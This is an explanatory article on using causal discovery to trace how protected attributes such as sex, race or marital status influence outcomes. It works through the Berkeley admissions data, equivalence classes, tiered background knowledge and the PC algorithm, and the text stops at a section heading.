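# Causal discovery for finding how protected attributes influence outcomes in real-world data

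## Causal graphs and the paths from a protected attribute to an outcome

Causal discovery infers causes and effects from data. A causal discovery algorithm takes a table of records, usually collected outside experiments, and returns a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. Researchers in several sciences use such algorithms where experiments would be costly or impossible. Fairness researchers use them to find out whether a protected attribute influences an outcome, and through which paths. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect. The outcome is the decision, score or result being studied, such as a loan, an income or a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending.

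The path matters because the same gap between two groups can have causes that call for different responses. Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the textbook example.

### The Berkeley admissions of 1973

For autumn 1973, Berkeley had 12,763 graduate applications complete enough to decide on, across about 101 departments and interdepartmental majors. It admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. R Documentation's *University California Berkeley Graduate Admissions* gives these figures in its summary of a 1975 *Science* article by Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and J. William O'Connell. Most later discussion uses only the six largest departments, which had 4,526 applicants and a wider gap. R Documentation's *Student Admissions at UC Berkeley* lists 1,198 of 2,691 men (44.5%) and 557 of 1,835 women (30.4%) as admitted to those departments.

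Within departments, women were at no general disadvantage. The rates below come from the University of Toronto's *Results*, a worked statistical analysis of the same applicants.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62.1% | 108 | 82.4% |
| B | 560 | 63.0% | 25 | 68.0% |
| C | 325 | 36.9% | 593 | 34.1% |
| D | 417 | 33.1% | 375 | 34.9% |
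| E | 191 | 27.7% | 393 | 23.9% |
| F | 373 | 5.9% | 341 | 7.0% |
| All six | 2,691 | 44.5% | 1,835 | 30.4% |

Women did better than men in four departments and slightly worse in C and E, and only the difference in A is too large to attribute easily to chance. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. It arises here because about half the men but only 7% of the women applied to A or B, which admitted 64% of their applicants. Everyone else applied to C, D, E and F, which together admitted 26%.

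The table's counts should be used with some care. According to the documentation of *UCB_applicants*, a version with one row per applicant, the 1975 article does not explicitly provide them. In *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015) print a copy of the table with 313 men admitted to department B instead of 353, which lowers the total to 4,486.

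Whether Berkeley discriminated against women depends on what counts as discrimination. A woman who applied to department D had about the same chance of admission as a man who did, but many women applied to departments that rejected most applicants. Bickel and his colleagues attributed this to schooling and socialization, which steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. But some departments may have had a reputation for treating women badly, or advertised themselves in ways that put women off, and the admissions table would look the same under either explanation.

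### The admissions as a causal graph

One can draw the case with three variables and three arrows: gender → department, gender → admission and department → admission. This is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes and no cycles. (Another name is directed acyclic graph, or DAG.) Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, derive the arrows from a simple picture of how data arise. Each variable takes its value from a function of some other variables plus background factors outside the model, and an arrow runs from every variable that the function may use. An arrow therefore permits an influence without asserting one. The strong assumptions lie in the arrows that are missing: to leave out gender → admission is to assume that the committees ignored gender altogether. (Some critics, among them Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's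 Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, object to treating sex as a cause in this way at all.)

Department is a mediator here, a variable on a causal path from the protected attribute to the outcome. A confounder is a common cause of two variables, which makes them associated even if neither causes the other. A collider is a variable caused by two others on a path, and conditioning on it can create a new association between them.

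The statistician William Kruskal raised a plausible example with Bickel about the Berkeley data. Suppose that an applicant's state of residence influenced both the choice of department and the committee's decision. Residence would then confound department and admission, and department would be a collider as well as a mediator, because arrows from gender and residence both point to it. Gender and residence may be unrelated among all applicants but related among applicants to one department. If few Californian women applied to engineering but many women from elsewhere did, the women applying there would come disproportionately from out of state, and a committee that favoured Californians would reject more of them without considering gender. Comparing admission rates within departments to correct the misleading total is therefore safe only if no such variable influenced both department choice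 and admission. The usual advice to "control for" as much as possible is a bad general rule, because controlling for a confounder removes a false association but controlling for a mediator removes part of the real effect.

The theory defines an effect in terms of an intervention. P(Y=1 | A=a) is the probability of the outcome among people who have the value a, whereas P(Y=1 | do(A=a)) is the probability that would result from setting A to a for everybody while every other mechanism stayed the same. In the graph, the do-operation deletes all arrows into A. Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that nobody intends to literally set a person's race or sex. The notation specifies which comparison is meant.

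### Total, direct, indirect and spurious effects

Let a₀ stand for a man, a₁ for a woman, d for a department and Y=1 for admission. The total effect of gender is its whole causal influence, along every path:

TE = P(Y=1 | do(a₁)) − P(Y=1 | do(a₀))

In the three-variable graph nothing causes gender, so setting it gives the same outcome rates as observing it. The total effect is therefore the difference in observed rates, 30.35% minus 44.52%, or −14.2 percentage points.

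The natural direct effect is the part through no measured mediator. It is the change in the admission rate if the committees saw women in place of men, while the applications went to the departments that men would have chosen. For discrete variables, with the sum running over departments, it is

NDE = Σ [P(Y=1 | a₁, d) − P(Y=1 | a₀, d)] × P(d | a₀)

The natural indirect effect is the part through the mediators. The committees go on seeing men, but the applications shift to women's pattern:

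NIE = Σ P(Y=1 | a₀, d) × [P(d | a₁) − P(d | a₀)]

On the Berkeley counts the direct effect is +7.1 points, in women's favour, and the indirect effect is −14.3.

One reason for defining the direct effect this way is that it matches legal language. Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001, posted online in 2013) quotes a US appeals court in *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, which said the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". *Fair Inference On Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) points out that the formula follows that sentence closely. Changing the employee's sex changes a₀ to a₁, and keeping everything else the same means leaving the mediators at the values they had under the original sex.

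The direct effect of +7.1 points and the indirect effect of −14.3 sum to −7.2, not to the total effect of −14.2. They don't add up because the women's advantage is almost entirely in department A, which drew 31% of the men's applications but only 6% of the women's. If the departments are weighted by women's applications instead, the direct effect shrinks to +0.1, and the sum is correct. Plečko and Bareinboim also get an exact sum, but they keep the direct effect at +7.1 and subtract the indirect effect of the reverse change, from woman to man. That effect is +21.3 points at Berkeley, which again gives −14.2. Pearl notes that in a linear system the direct effect does not depend on the values at which the mediators are held, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total.

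Admissions are not linear, and department A, which had 108 women applicants, alone supplies 6.2 of the 7.1 points. The records also include no measure of qualifications, so the 82% admission rate for women in A may reflect a small group of very good applicants rather than favour. The direct effect is only as trustworthy as the assumption that nothing unrecorded influences both department and admission, or gives men and women within a department different chances for some other reason.

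Opposite effects in different groups can also cancel out in an average. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a hypothetical startup that hires young women at a rate 20 percentage points below young men, and older men at a rate 20 points below older women. With equal numbers of young and old applicants, the natural direct effect of gender is zero, although every decision depends on gender. If the graph is right, a nonzero direct effect is therefore evidence that the outcome depends directly on the protected attribute, but a zero effect does not rule this out.

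The spurious effect is the association due to confounding, which is not causal. It is the difference between the observed gap and the total effect. At Berkeley it is zero by assumption. In criminal records it need not be, since defendants of different races may also differ in age, and age may influence the outcome without being a result of race. If C is such a confounder, and there are no others, the total effect compares people with the same value of C and then averages over the whole population:

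TE = Σ [P(Y=1 | a₁, c) − P(Y=1 | a₀, c)] × P(c)

### Why the gap alone cannot separate them

Plečko and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with two made-up universities. In both, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to the sciences and the rest to arts and humanities. The first university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of the others, whatever their gender. The second admits 24% of men and 10% of women, regardless of department. Both universities therefore admit men at a rate 14 percentage points higher than women. The gap is wholly indirect at the first university and wholly direct at the second, which would be a blatant case of discrimination. A court could not tell the two cases apart from the gap alone.

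Here, data on departments would settle the question, because the first university has no gap within departments and the second has a gap of 14 points. More data does not always help. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) compares two graphs that differ only in the direction of one arrow. A third variable is a mediator in the first graph, where the protected attribute causes it, and a confounder in the second, where it causes the protected attribute, so the formulas differ.

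The Berkeley table shows how much can hang on this. With department as a mediator, the total effect of being a woman is −14.2 points. With department as a confounder, the right procedure is to reweight both sexes to one common mix of departments, which is what Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, do for other reasons. They get 39% for men and 43% for women, a total effect of about +4. The counts are identical, and one reversed arrow has changed the sign. At Berkeley nobody would draw that arrow from department to gender, because gender comes first. With race and age, or education and marital status, the order is less obvious. (Binkytė and colleagues themselves slip a little here. They weight the direct effect by P(c) in both graphs, whereas their own definition requires P(c | a₀) when C is a mediator. At Berkeley that would turn 7.1 points into 4.3.)

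Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, prove a general result of this kind for prediction algorithms. They show that no criterion computed from the full joint distribution of the protected attribute, the features and the true outcome can in general determine whether an optimal predictor is influenced by the protected attribute in a way that no legitimate mediator accounts for. Their proof gives two graphs that can generate the same distribution. Unlike the reversed arrow in the Berkeley example, this match depends on a numerical coincidence, so the theorem describes a worst case.

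### Proxy and explaining variables

Even when the graph is known and the effects are computed, the indirect effect needs interpretation, because a mediator's influence can be legitimate or illegitimate. The literature calls a mediator with legitimate influence an explaining variable, and one with illegitimate influence a proxy, or redlining, variable. The word redlining comes from lending, where a bank that refuses loans by postal code can exclude a racial group without asking anybody's race.

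Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, use a hiring example in which gender influences both education and hobbies, and an employer considers both. They treat the path through education as fair and the path through hobbies as unfair. The natural indirect effect combines the effects along both paths. A path-specific effect separates them by changing gender along only the chosen paths and keeping it at its original value along all others. Nabi and Shpitser hold that discrimination is the presence of certain path-specific effects. Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016), in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*, use this idea to test for discrimination, which they judge to be present if the effect along the direct path, or along the paths through redlining variables, exceeds a threshold such as 5 points.

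The result of that test on the Berkeley data depends on how department is labelled. If department is a proxy, there is an indirect effect of −14.3 points against women, nearly three times the threshold. If it is an explaining variable, that effect drops out, leaving only a direct effect in women's favour. No algorithm can assign these labels from the data alone, because the data are the same under either label. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a proxy as "nothing more than a descendant" of the protected attribute that we choose to label as one, and a resolving variable (their term for an explaining variable) as one whose dependence on the attribute we accept as non-discriminatory.

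They also point out that the conclusion depends on how unlabelled variables are treated by default. Under what they call the skeptic viewpoint, every path from the protected attribute to the outcome is suspect unless an explaining variable blocks it, while under the benevolent viewpoint every path is acceptable unless it runs through a proxy. An unlabelled mediator is therefore suspect under the first viewpoint and acceptable under the second, and a dataset with a dozen variables will have several.

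A variable that counts as explaining in one setting may not in another. Education is the standard explaining variable in this literature, but in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the mediator was a high-school diploma, which the company required for its better jobs and which fewer Black applicants held. The US Supreme Court ruled against the company because it had not shown that the requirement was related to performance in those jobs. A causal graph can isolate the path through the diploma, but judging whether the diploma is relevant requires knowledge of the work.

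### Where the graph comes from

Almost everything above assumes that the causal graph is already available. Zhang, Wu and Wu write, "We assume that a causal graph G can be built". Binkytė and colleagues regard the lack of a graph as the main obstacle to causal work on fairness, and note that most of the literature does not address it. A graph can come from experts, experiments or data.

Experts can draw a graph from what they know, as everyone does for the Berkeley admissions example. But a graph over ten variables requires a judgement about each of 45 pairs, and on social questions the experts may disagree about the arrows at issue. Experiments are the most reliable source where they are possible, but researchers cannot assign race or sex at random, though they can vary a signal of it, such as the name on a job application. The remaining source is observational data, from which causal discovery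 tries to infer the graph.

Causal discovery algorithms fall into three main families. Constraint-based methods test which variables are independent, given the values of others, and keep the graphs consistent with the results. Score-based methods search for the graph that best fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Methods in the third family make assumptions about the form of the relationships, such as that they are linear with non-Gaussian noise, and can then direct arrows that independence tests leave undirected.

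Researchers have tried these methods on a small number of datasets, and they use two especially often. One is the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census survey. The outcome is whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the usual protected attribute is sex. Bonchi and colleagues use a version with 48,842 people and attributes such as age, race, education and marital status, while Binkytė and colleagues use 32,561 people. Unlike at Berkeley, no committee decided these outcomes. A direct arrow from sex to income would reflect both the conduct of many employers and every mediator that the survey left out, which makes it much harder to read as discrimination by anyone in particular.

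The COMPAS data cover defendants in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica compiled them for a 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They include race, sex, age, prior offences, risk scores and later arrests. Studies of these data examine different outcomes. Plečko and Bareinboim study the tool's predictions, and report that the rate of high-risk classifications was 9 percentage points higher for non-white defendants than for white ones. Binkytė and colleagues study violent reoffending within two years, where the racial gap is 12.5 percentage points. They treat prior offences as an explaining variable, but someone who believes that the police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct would treat prior offences as a proxy for race.

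## Graphs that the same data cannot tell apart

Observational data show which variables vary together, and which pairs stop doing so after controlling for other variables. Usually several causal graphs fit the same pattern, and they can differ in how much a protected attribute influences the outcome.

### Chains, forks and colliders

Two arrows can connect three variables in three ways. In a chain, such as sex → schooling → income, the middle variable is a mediator. If there is no other connection, sex and income are associated in the whole population but independent among people with the same schooling. In a fork, such as prior convictions ← age → grey hair, the middle variable is a confounder. The fork produces the same pattern as the chain, with convictions and grey hair associated overall but independent among people of the same age. A collider, such as talent → hired ← family connections,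 produces the opposite pattern. Talent and connections may be independent among all applicants but associated among those hired.

Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, use Bayes' law to show why data cannot distinguish a chain from a fork. The chain a → b → c needs the probabilities P(a), P(b|a) and P(c|b). The fork a ← b → c needs P(b), P(a|b) and P(c|b). Since P(a)P(b|a) = P(b)P(a|b), the first set determines the second, so either graph can generate any data the other can. The collider a → b ← c needs P(b|a,c), which neither set determines.

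The d-separation rule extends this to graphs of any size. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path has a chain or fork whose middle variable is in Z. Z also blocks a path if the path has a collider and neither the collider nor any of its effects is in Z. If Z blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them. In Kruskal's Berkeley example, comparing applicants within a department opens the blocked path gender → department ← residence → admission.

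The causal Markov condition connects the graph to the data. Under this condition, a variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes, so any two variables that a set Z d-separates in the graph are independent given Z in the data. Bang, Witte and colleagues (2024) note in *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* that this requires the graph to include every common cause of its variables, an assumption called causal sufficiency. Discovery reasons in the other direction, from independences to the graph, so it also needs faithfulness, the assumption that the data contain no independences except those that d-separation implies.

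### When two graphs are equivalent

Verma and Pearl showed that, under these assumptions, independences cannot distinguish two graphs if and only if the graphs have the same adjacencies (the same pairs joined by an arrow, in either direction) and the same unshielded colliders. An unshielded collider, or v-structure, is a collider x → m ← y in which x and y are not adjacent.

Adjacency is detectable because two variables are adjacent exactly when no set of other variables d-separates them. Unshielded colliders are also detectable from the separating sets. Suppose x and y are both adjacent to m but not to each other. If m is a collider between them, no set that separates x from y includes m; otherwise, every such set does. If x and y are adjacent, no set separates them, so this check on the direction of the arrows is unavailable.

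All the graphs that share these features form a Markov equivalence class. The usual summary of a class is a CPDAG (completed partially directed acyclic graph). An edge in the CPDAG is an arrow if it points the same way in every graph in the class, and an undirected line if it doesn't. The chain a → b → c belongs to a class of three graphs, whose CPDAG is a — b — c. The unshielded collider a → b ← c is the only graph in its class, so its CPDAG keeps both arrows.

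### One dataset, two total effects

Marital status is a protected attribute in US credit law, and it makes a convenient invented example. Let A=1 stand for married, C=1 for having a steady job and Y=1 for getting a loan. Half the people are married. The probability of a steady job is 0.8 for the married and 0.4 for the unmarried, and P(Y=1) = 0.2 + 0.4C + 0.1A. Among 1,000 people, that gives:

| Married | Steady job | People | Got the loan |
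|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Yes | No | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| No | Yes | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| No | No | 300 | 60 (20%) |

Overall, 62% of the married and 36% of the unmarried get the loan, a gap of 0.26.

Suppose first that marriage influences employment, A → C, perhaps because married people look harder for secure work. Employment is then a mediator, and the total effect of marriage is the whole 0.26. The direct effect is 0.10, and the indirect effect is 0.4 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.16.

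Now suppose that employment influences marriage, C → A, perhaps because people with steady jobs are more likely to marry. Employment is then a confounder. Among people with the same employment status, marriage raises the approval rate by 0.10, which is its total effect. The other 0.16 of the gap in approval rates is spurious. This second graph fits the same table with different probabilities: 60% of people have steady jobs, and two thirds of them are married, compared with a quarter of everyone else.

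The direct effect is 0.10 under both graphs. The other 0.16 is an effect of being married only under the first graph. If a court regarded steady employment as a proxy for marriage, only the first graph would support a finding of indirect discrimination.

A larger sample would not help distinguish the two graphs. It would give more precise estimates of the four approval rates and the sizes of the four groups, but both graphs can reproduce any values of these exactly. Score-based methods do no better than independence tests here, because the usual score, the Bayesian information criterion, is the same for every graph in an equivalence class.

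The data are compatible with six graphs, not just two. All three variables are adjacent, so there are no unshielded triples, and all six ways of drawing the arrows without a cycle are equivalent. The CPDAG therefore has three undirected lines. In three of the six graphs, the loan decision comes before marriage, so the total effect of marriage on the decision is zero. In another, marriage comes first and the loan decision influences employment, so the whole 0.26 is direct. Most people would rule out these four graphs because the lender's decision came last. This is reasonable, but it relies on knowing the order of events, which the table does not record.

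### Adding what is already known

Meek's *Causal inference and causal explanation with background knowledge* (1995, posted online in 2013) shows how to combine such knowledge with a CPDAG. The analyst lists arrows that the graph must contain and arrows that it must not. Forbidding one direction of an undirected line turns it into an arrow the other way, which can force the direction of other lines. Four rules are enough to find all the consequences. They are given below as *Causal Discovery under Off-Target Interventions* (2024) states them, and each directs an undirected line x — y as x → y.

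| Rule | Condition | What y → x would do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | w → x, and w is not adjacent to y | Make x a new unshielded collider |
| 2 | x → w → y | Create a cycle |
| 3 | w → y ← z, x is adjacent to both w and z, and w is not adjacent to z | Force w → x ← z, a new unshielded collider |
| 4 | z → w → y, x is adjacent to both w and z, and y is not adjacent to z | Force z → x ← y, a new unshielded collider |

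Meek proved that the first three rules are enough to turn a graph with only its unshielded colliders directed into the full CPDAG, and that all four are enough when there is background knowledge. Applying all four rules with background knowledge gives a maximally oriented partially directed acyclic graph (MPDAG), which represents the members of the equivalence class that agree with that knowledge.

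The loan example shows how the rules work, and how measuring another variable can settle directions that adding more people to the data cannot. Suppose the records include B, whether a large employer opened nearby some years earlier, and that B affects employment but has no other connection to marriage or loans. If marriage influences employment, B and marriage will be independent overall but associated among people with steady jobs. That makes B → C ← A an unshielded collider. Rule 1 then gives C → Y and rule 2 gives A → Y, so the whole graph is directed. If employment influences marriage instead, there is no unshielded collider and every line stays undirected. But the analyst knows that the employer arrived first, so B → C, and rule 1 gives C → A and C → Y. Only the line between marriage and the loan remains, and the order of events settles its direction. Variables like B are hard to find.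 A new employer may also attract young couples to the area, in which case B is adjacent to marriage and the argument fails.

An MPDAG needs more careful reading than a CPDAG. *Interpreting and using CPDAGs with background knowledge* (Perković, Kalisch and Maathuis, 2017) gives an example with four variables, in which every pair except A and C is adjacent and no edge is directed. The equivalence class contains ten DAGs, and learning that D → B reduces it to five. The undirected path B — C — D still looks as if B might influence D through C, but B → C → D would form a cycle with D → B, so none of the five DAGs contains it. Someone looking for causal paths from a protected attribute to an outcome could easily report one that cannot exist.

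Software can also mishandle background knowledge. In *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery*, Schubert, Aslanidis and colleagues (2026) tested software on cases where the analyst rules out a link in both directions, as one might for race and a credit decision if the lender's formula did not use race. Suppose that race influences income and income influences the decision. With no other knowledge, the right output is race — income — decision. On a three-variable chain like this, the packages pcalg and causal-learn returned the equivalent of race → income ← decision, which makes the decision a cause of the applicant's income. They skip the independence test for the excluded pair and proceed as if the two were independent even with no other variable held fixed. A third package, Tetrad, makes the opposite error and leaves real colliders undirected. In most of the experiments,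 giving existing software more true background knowledge made its graphs less accurate. Schubert and colleagues propose postponing the test instead of skipping it.

### Tiers

Most fairness studies supply background knowledge by grouping variables into tiers in time order, where variables in later tiers cannot cause those in earlier ones. For the COMPAS data, Binkytė and colleagues put race, sex and age in the first tier, prior offences in the second and reoffending in the third. For the Adult data, they put age and sex first, then education and marital status, then type of employer, working hours and income.

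A tier order rules out arrows from later tiers to earlier ones, but it does not require any arrow to exist. If the data show that two variables in different tiers are adjacent, the arrow must run from the earlier to the later. If they are not adjacent, the tiers add nothing. Because tiers forbid only one direction of each link, they do not trigger the software fault described above. They also avoid the misleading paths that Perković and her colleagues warn about. Bang and Didelez (2023), in *Do we become wiser with time?*, proved that undirected paths in a tiered MPDAG have the same meaning as in a CPDAG, and that once the CPDAG is known, rule 1 alone is enough to derive everything the tiers imply.

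In simulations with 6,000 random graphs of 25 variables, they also found that separating the early variables into tiers directed more edges than separating the late ones in equal detail, because an arrow near the start of a path can direct the rest of it through rule 1. In an example based on a study of children's health, the time order of two survey waves directed only two additional edges, and every edge within the first wave stayed undirected. Placing the mother's age before smoking in pregnancy, and both before the remaining variables, directed the entire graph.

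This is a problem for fairness research because the first tier, which holds the protected attributes, is the hardest to divide. Binkytė and colleagues found an undirected line between race and age in the COMPAS data and another between sex and age in Adult. They computed effects with such lines pointing each way, which is one reason their estimates of discrimination range so widely. But either direction is hard to believe. Changing a person's race would not change their date of birth, and getting older does not change anyone's race. An association between the two is more likely to come from migration, birth rates or mortality, or from differences in who gets arrested at what age. A graph that allows only arrows between measured variables cannot represent any of these.

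When all three variables are adjacent, as in the loan example, each tier boundary provides information that no other boundary can. Putting the loan last leaves two possible values for the total effect, 0.26 and 0.10. Putting marriage first, with employment and the loan together in the second tier, fixes the total effect at 0.26, but the direct effect could be 0.10 or the full 0.26.

Tiers can make causal discovery more accurate. When an algorithm checks whether some set separates two variables, it never needs to condition on anything later than both of them, so it can run fewer tests and make fewer errors. Bang and colleagues report better graphs from finite samples as a result. *Score-Based Causal Discovery with Temporal Background Information* (2025) extends tiers to score-based search by giving a score of minus infinity to any graph that violates them. Larsen, Ekstrøm and Petersen prove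 there that with enough data the resulting class contains the true graph. Their proof assumes no unmeasured confounders and only Gaussian variables, so it does not cover data that include race or sex, which are not Gaussian.

Bang and Didelez (2025), in *Constraint-based causal discovery with tiered background knowledge and latent variables*, dropped the assumption of causal sufficiency, so the tiers support weaker conclusions. If race is in an earlier tier than prior offences and the two are adjacent, prior offences do not cause race, but race does not necessarily cause prior offences, because an unmeasured common cause could produce the association. They proved that their algorithm draws no wrong conclusions if its independence tests and tiers are correct. It is still an open question whether the known rules extract everything that the tiers imply.

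Tiers are also a fairly coarse way to express background knowledge. *Cluster-Dags as Powerful Background Knowledge For Causal Discovery* (2025) replaces them with a graph of arrows between groups of variables. An analyst can then specify that family background and local labour-market conditions both influence employment but not each other, which a tier order cannot express.

### Does anything come before a protected attribute?

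Putting a protected attribute alone in the first tier assumes that nothing else in the data causes it. If that assumption is false, the error can be large. In the loan example, it gives a total effect of 0.26 even if employment influences marriage and the correct effect is 0.10. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studies predictions that would have been the same for a given person had the attribute been different. Such a prediction may use any variable that the attribute does not influence. The paper shows that if the attribute has no causes in the graph, an MPDAG is as good as the full graph for identifying those variables. Later fairness methods built on partly known graphs include Zuo, Li and colleagues' *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs* (2024) and *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026).

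For sex as recorded at birth, the assumption is about as safe as any in this field. It is less simple for race. Nothing in an adult's loan file changed their race, but their ancestry influenced both their race and the wealth of the family they were born into. If the file includes parental wealth and the analyst puts it in the second tier, any association between race and parental wealth becomes an arrow from race to parental wealth, even though the applicant's race did not make their parents poor. The analysis then counts the spurious part of the gap as an indirect effect of race.

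Date of birth belongs in the first tier, since nothing in the records could have caused it. But the age in a court file is usually age at some event, such as an arrest, and age at arrest arguably does not belong in that tier. Heavy policing of a neighbourhood could lead to earlier arrests, and so lower the recorded ages of the people who live there.

Marital status has causes, including age and probably income. The Adult tiers place it before income, but the census survey recorded both at about the same time, and a person's income can rise before they marry. Bang and Didelez remark that time order has the advantage of being correct, whereas other grounds for tiers may be less certain. The order of marriage and income in Adult rests on those other grounds. Bang and Didelez suggest merging tiers when people disagree about their order, which leaves some edges undirected but avoids imposing a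 wrong direction.

Merging does not fully solve the problem of religion. Many people take their religion from their parents before any schooling, while others convert as adults, perhaps because of where they studied or whom they married. The influence between religion and education therefore runs in different directions for different people, and an acyclic graph with one variable for each cannot contain both arrows. Recording religion twice, in childhood and now, would solve this, but few administrative datasets would allow it. Bang and Didelez treat repeated measurements this way in health studies, where physical activity in childhood and in adolescence are separate variables in separate tiers.

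Recorded race raises a further problem because other variables can influence what is recorded. If a police officer fills in the form, the entry may depend on the suspect's name or on the neighbourhood where the arrest took place. If it depends on the neighbourhood, the arrow should run from neighbourhood to recorded race. A tier order with race first would reverse that arrow, and the graph would then show neighbourhood as a mediator of discrimination instead of a cause of the record.

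## Discovery by testing independence: the PC algorithm

The orientation rules in the previous section start from a list of independences. Real records don't include this list, so constraint-based methods use statistical tests on the counts to judge which variables are independent. The best known of these methods is the PC algorithm, named after two of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. Several early studies used PC to find the graph on which they measured discrimination.

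### How PC works

The obvious approach is to test every pair of variables given every subset of the others. PC reaches the same result with fewer tests. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, describe its steps:

1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. Test each pair for independence with nothing held fixed. If the two are independent, remove their edge and record the empty set as their separating set.
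3. Test each pair that is still joined given one other variable, then given two, and so on, choosing these variables only from the current neighbours of one member of the pair. Whenever a test finds independence, remove the edge and record the separating set. Stop when no variable has enough neighbours to form a larger set.
4. Find every unshielded triple x — m — y. If m is not in the recorded set that separated x from y, direct both edges into m, which makes it a collider.
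5. Apply the first three of Meek's rules until they direct no more edges.

Step 3 only needs to consider neighbours because, if two variables in an acyclic graph are not adjacent, conditioning on the direct causes of one of them is enough to separate them. Those direct causes are neighbours of that variable, and PC keeps them as neighbours unless a test gives the wrong result.

Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that PC returns the correct CPDAG if every test gives the right answer and the data are faithful to an acyclic graph of the measured variables. This requires causal sufficiency, and records that were not selected in a way that depends on the variables. (FCI, an extension of PC, allows for unmeasured common causes.)

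With real data, each test gives a p-value, the probability of an association at least as strong as the observed one if the two variables were independent. PC keeps the edge if the p-value is below a threshold α, often 0.01 or 0.05, and removes it otherwise. Because PC runs many tests, α is not the error rate of the whole graph. Colombo and Maathuis treat α as a tuning parameter and note that smaller values tend to give graphs with fewer edges. In *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) proved that PC finds the right answer in large samples if the variables are Gaussian and the graph is sparse. They also argued from simulations that the choice of α makes little difference.

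PC's running time depends mostly on how densely the variables are connected. According to *Achieving Non-Discrimination in Data Release* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2016), PC needs at most n²(n−1)^(k−1)/(k−1)! tests for n variables with at most k neighbours each. For 11 variables, this is 6,050 tests if k is 3, but about 333,000 if k is 10. PC also takes longer when variables have more categories. It took 52 seconds on a version of the Adult data with two values per variable, and 75 minutes on the original.

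### The Berkeley admissions again

The Berkeley table has only three variables, so one can run PC on it by hand. The usual test for categorical data is the chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected under independence. Its degrees of freedom are the number of independent comparisons it makes.

With nothing held fixed, all three pairs are clearly dependent. The statistic is 92 for gender and admission (1 degree of freedom), 1,068 for gender and department (5 degrees of freedom), and 779 for department and admission (5 degrees of freedom). The p-values are very small, so PC keeps all three edges.

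PC then tests each pair given the third variable. Gender and department remain dependent given admission (chi-squared of 1,016 on 10 degrees of freedom), as do department and admission given gender (715 on 10). The result is borderline only for gender and admission given department. The statistic for this test is the sum of the chi-squared statistics from each department. In department A, 601 of 933 applicants were admitted, so about 70 of the 108 women would have been admitted if gender made no difference, but 89 were.

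| Department | Women's admission rate minus men's (points) | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| A | +20.3 | 17.25 |
| B | +5.0 | 0.25 |
| C | −2.9 | 0.75 |
| D | +1.8 | 0.30 |
| E | −3.8 | 1.00 |
| F | +1.1 | 0.38 |
| Sum | | 19.94 |

A sum of 19.94 on 6 degrees of freedom has a p-value of 0.0028. Department A contributes most of the sum. The other five departments add up to 2.69, which has a p-value of about 0.75.

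At a threshold of 0.01, PC keeps the edge between gender and admission. All three variables are then adjacent, so PC cannot direct any of the edges, as in the loan example. Only one of the six possible graphs fits the time order, in which gender comes first, department second and admission last.

At a threshold of 0.001, PC removes the edge between gender and admission and records department as the separating set. Department is therefore not a collider, which leaves the three equivalent graphs in which it is a mediator or a common cause. Since gender comes before the choice of department, the first arrow is gender → department, and rule 1 gives department → admission.

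The two thresholds lead to different conclusions about the university. In the first graph, the direct effect of being a woman is +7.1 points, as computed earlier. In the second, it is zero because there is no arrow from gender to the outcome, and the indirect effect is −15.6 points. A fairness study often depends on one edge, and here a change in α removes it, though Kalisch and Bühlmann may well be right that α matters little for the overall accuracy of a large graph.

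### What a kept or removed edge means

A kept edge does not show which group is disadvantaged, because the chi-squared test squares the differences and so discards their signs. In the Berkeley data, the edge between gender and admission survives the test given department because one department admitted women at a much higher rate than men. But someone who knew that Berkeley admitted a larger share of the men overall might well conclude from the edge that the committees were biased against women.

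The choice of test can also change the result. The Mantel–Haenszel test adds up the signed differences across departments, so it is good at detecting a consistent bias but can miss a bias against women in some departments and against men in others. On the Berkeley counts, its statistic is 1.5 on 1 degree of freedom (p-value about 0.22), so PC would remove the edge at any usual threshold.

A removed edge means only that the test did not find enough evidence of dependence. At the 0.001 threshold, PC removes the Berkeley edge despite a p-value of 0.0028, which most researchers would call fairly strong evidence against independence. Dependence is even harder to detect in small groups. Department B had only 25 women applicants, so their admission rate would have had to differ from the men's by about 32 percentage points for that department alone to pass the threshold.

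A strict threshold makes PC remove more edges, and a missing edge is the strong causal claim. Strictness is therefore less cautious here than in most of science, where it guards against reporting effects that do not exist. An employer who wanted a graph with no arrow from sex to pay could get one by lowering α or supplying fewer records. Zhang and colleagues write that a missing arrow represents a zero direct effect, which is true of the correct graph but not necessarily of the one PC returns.

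### Measuring discrimination on a PC graph

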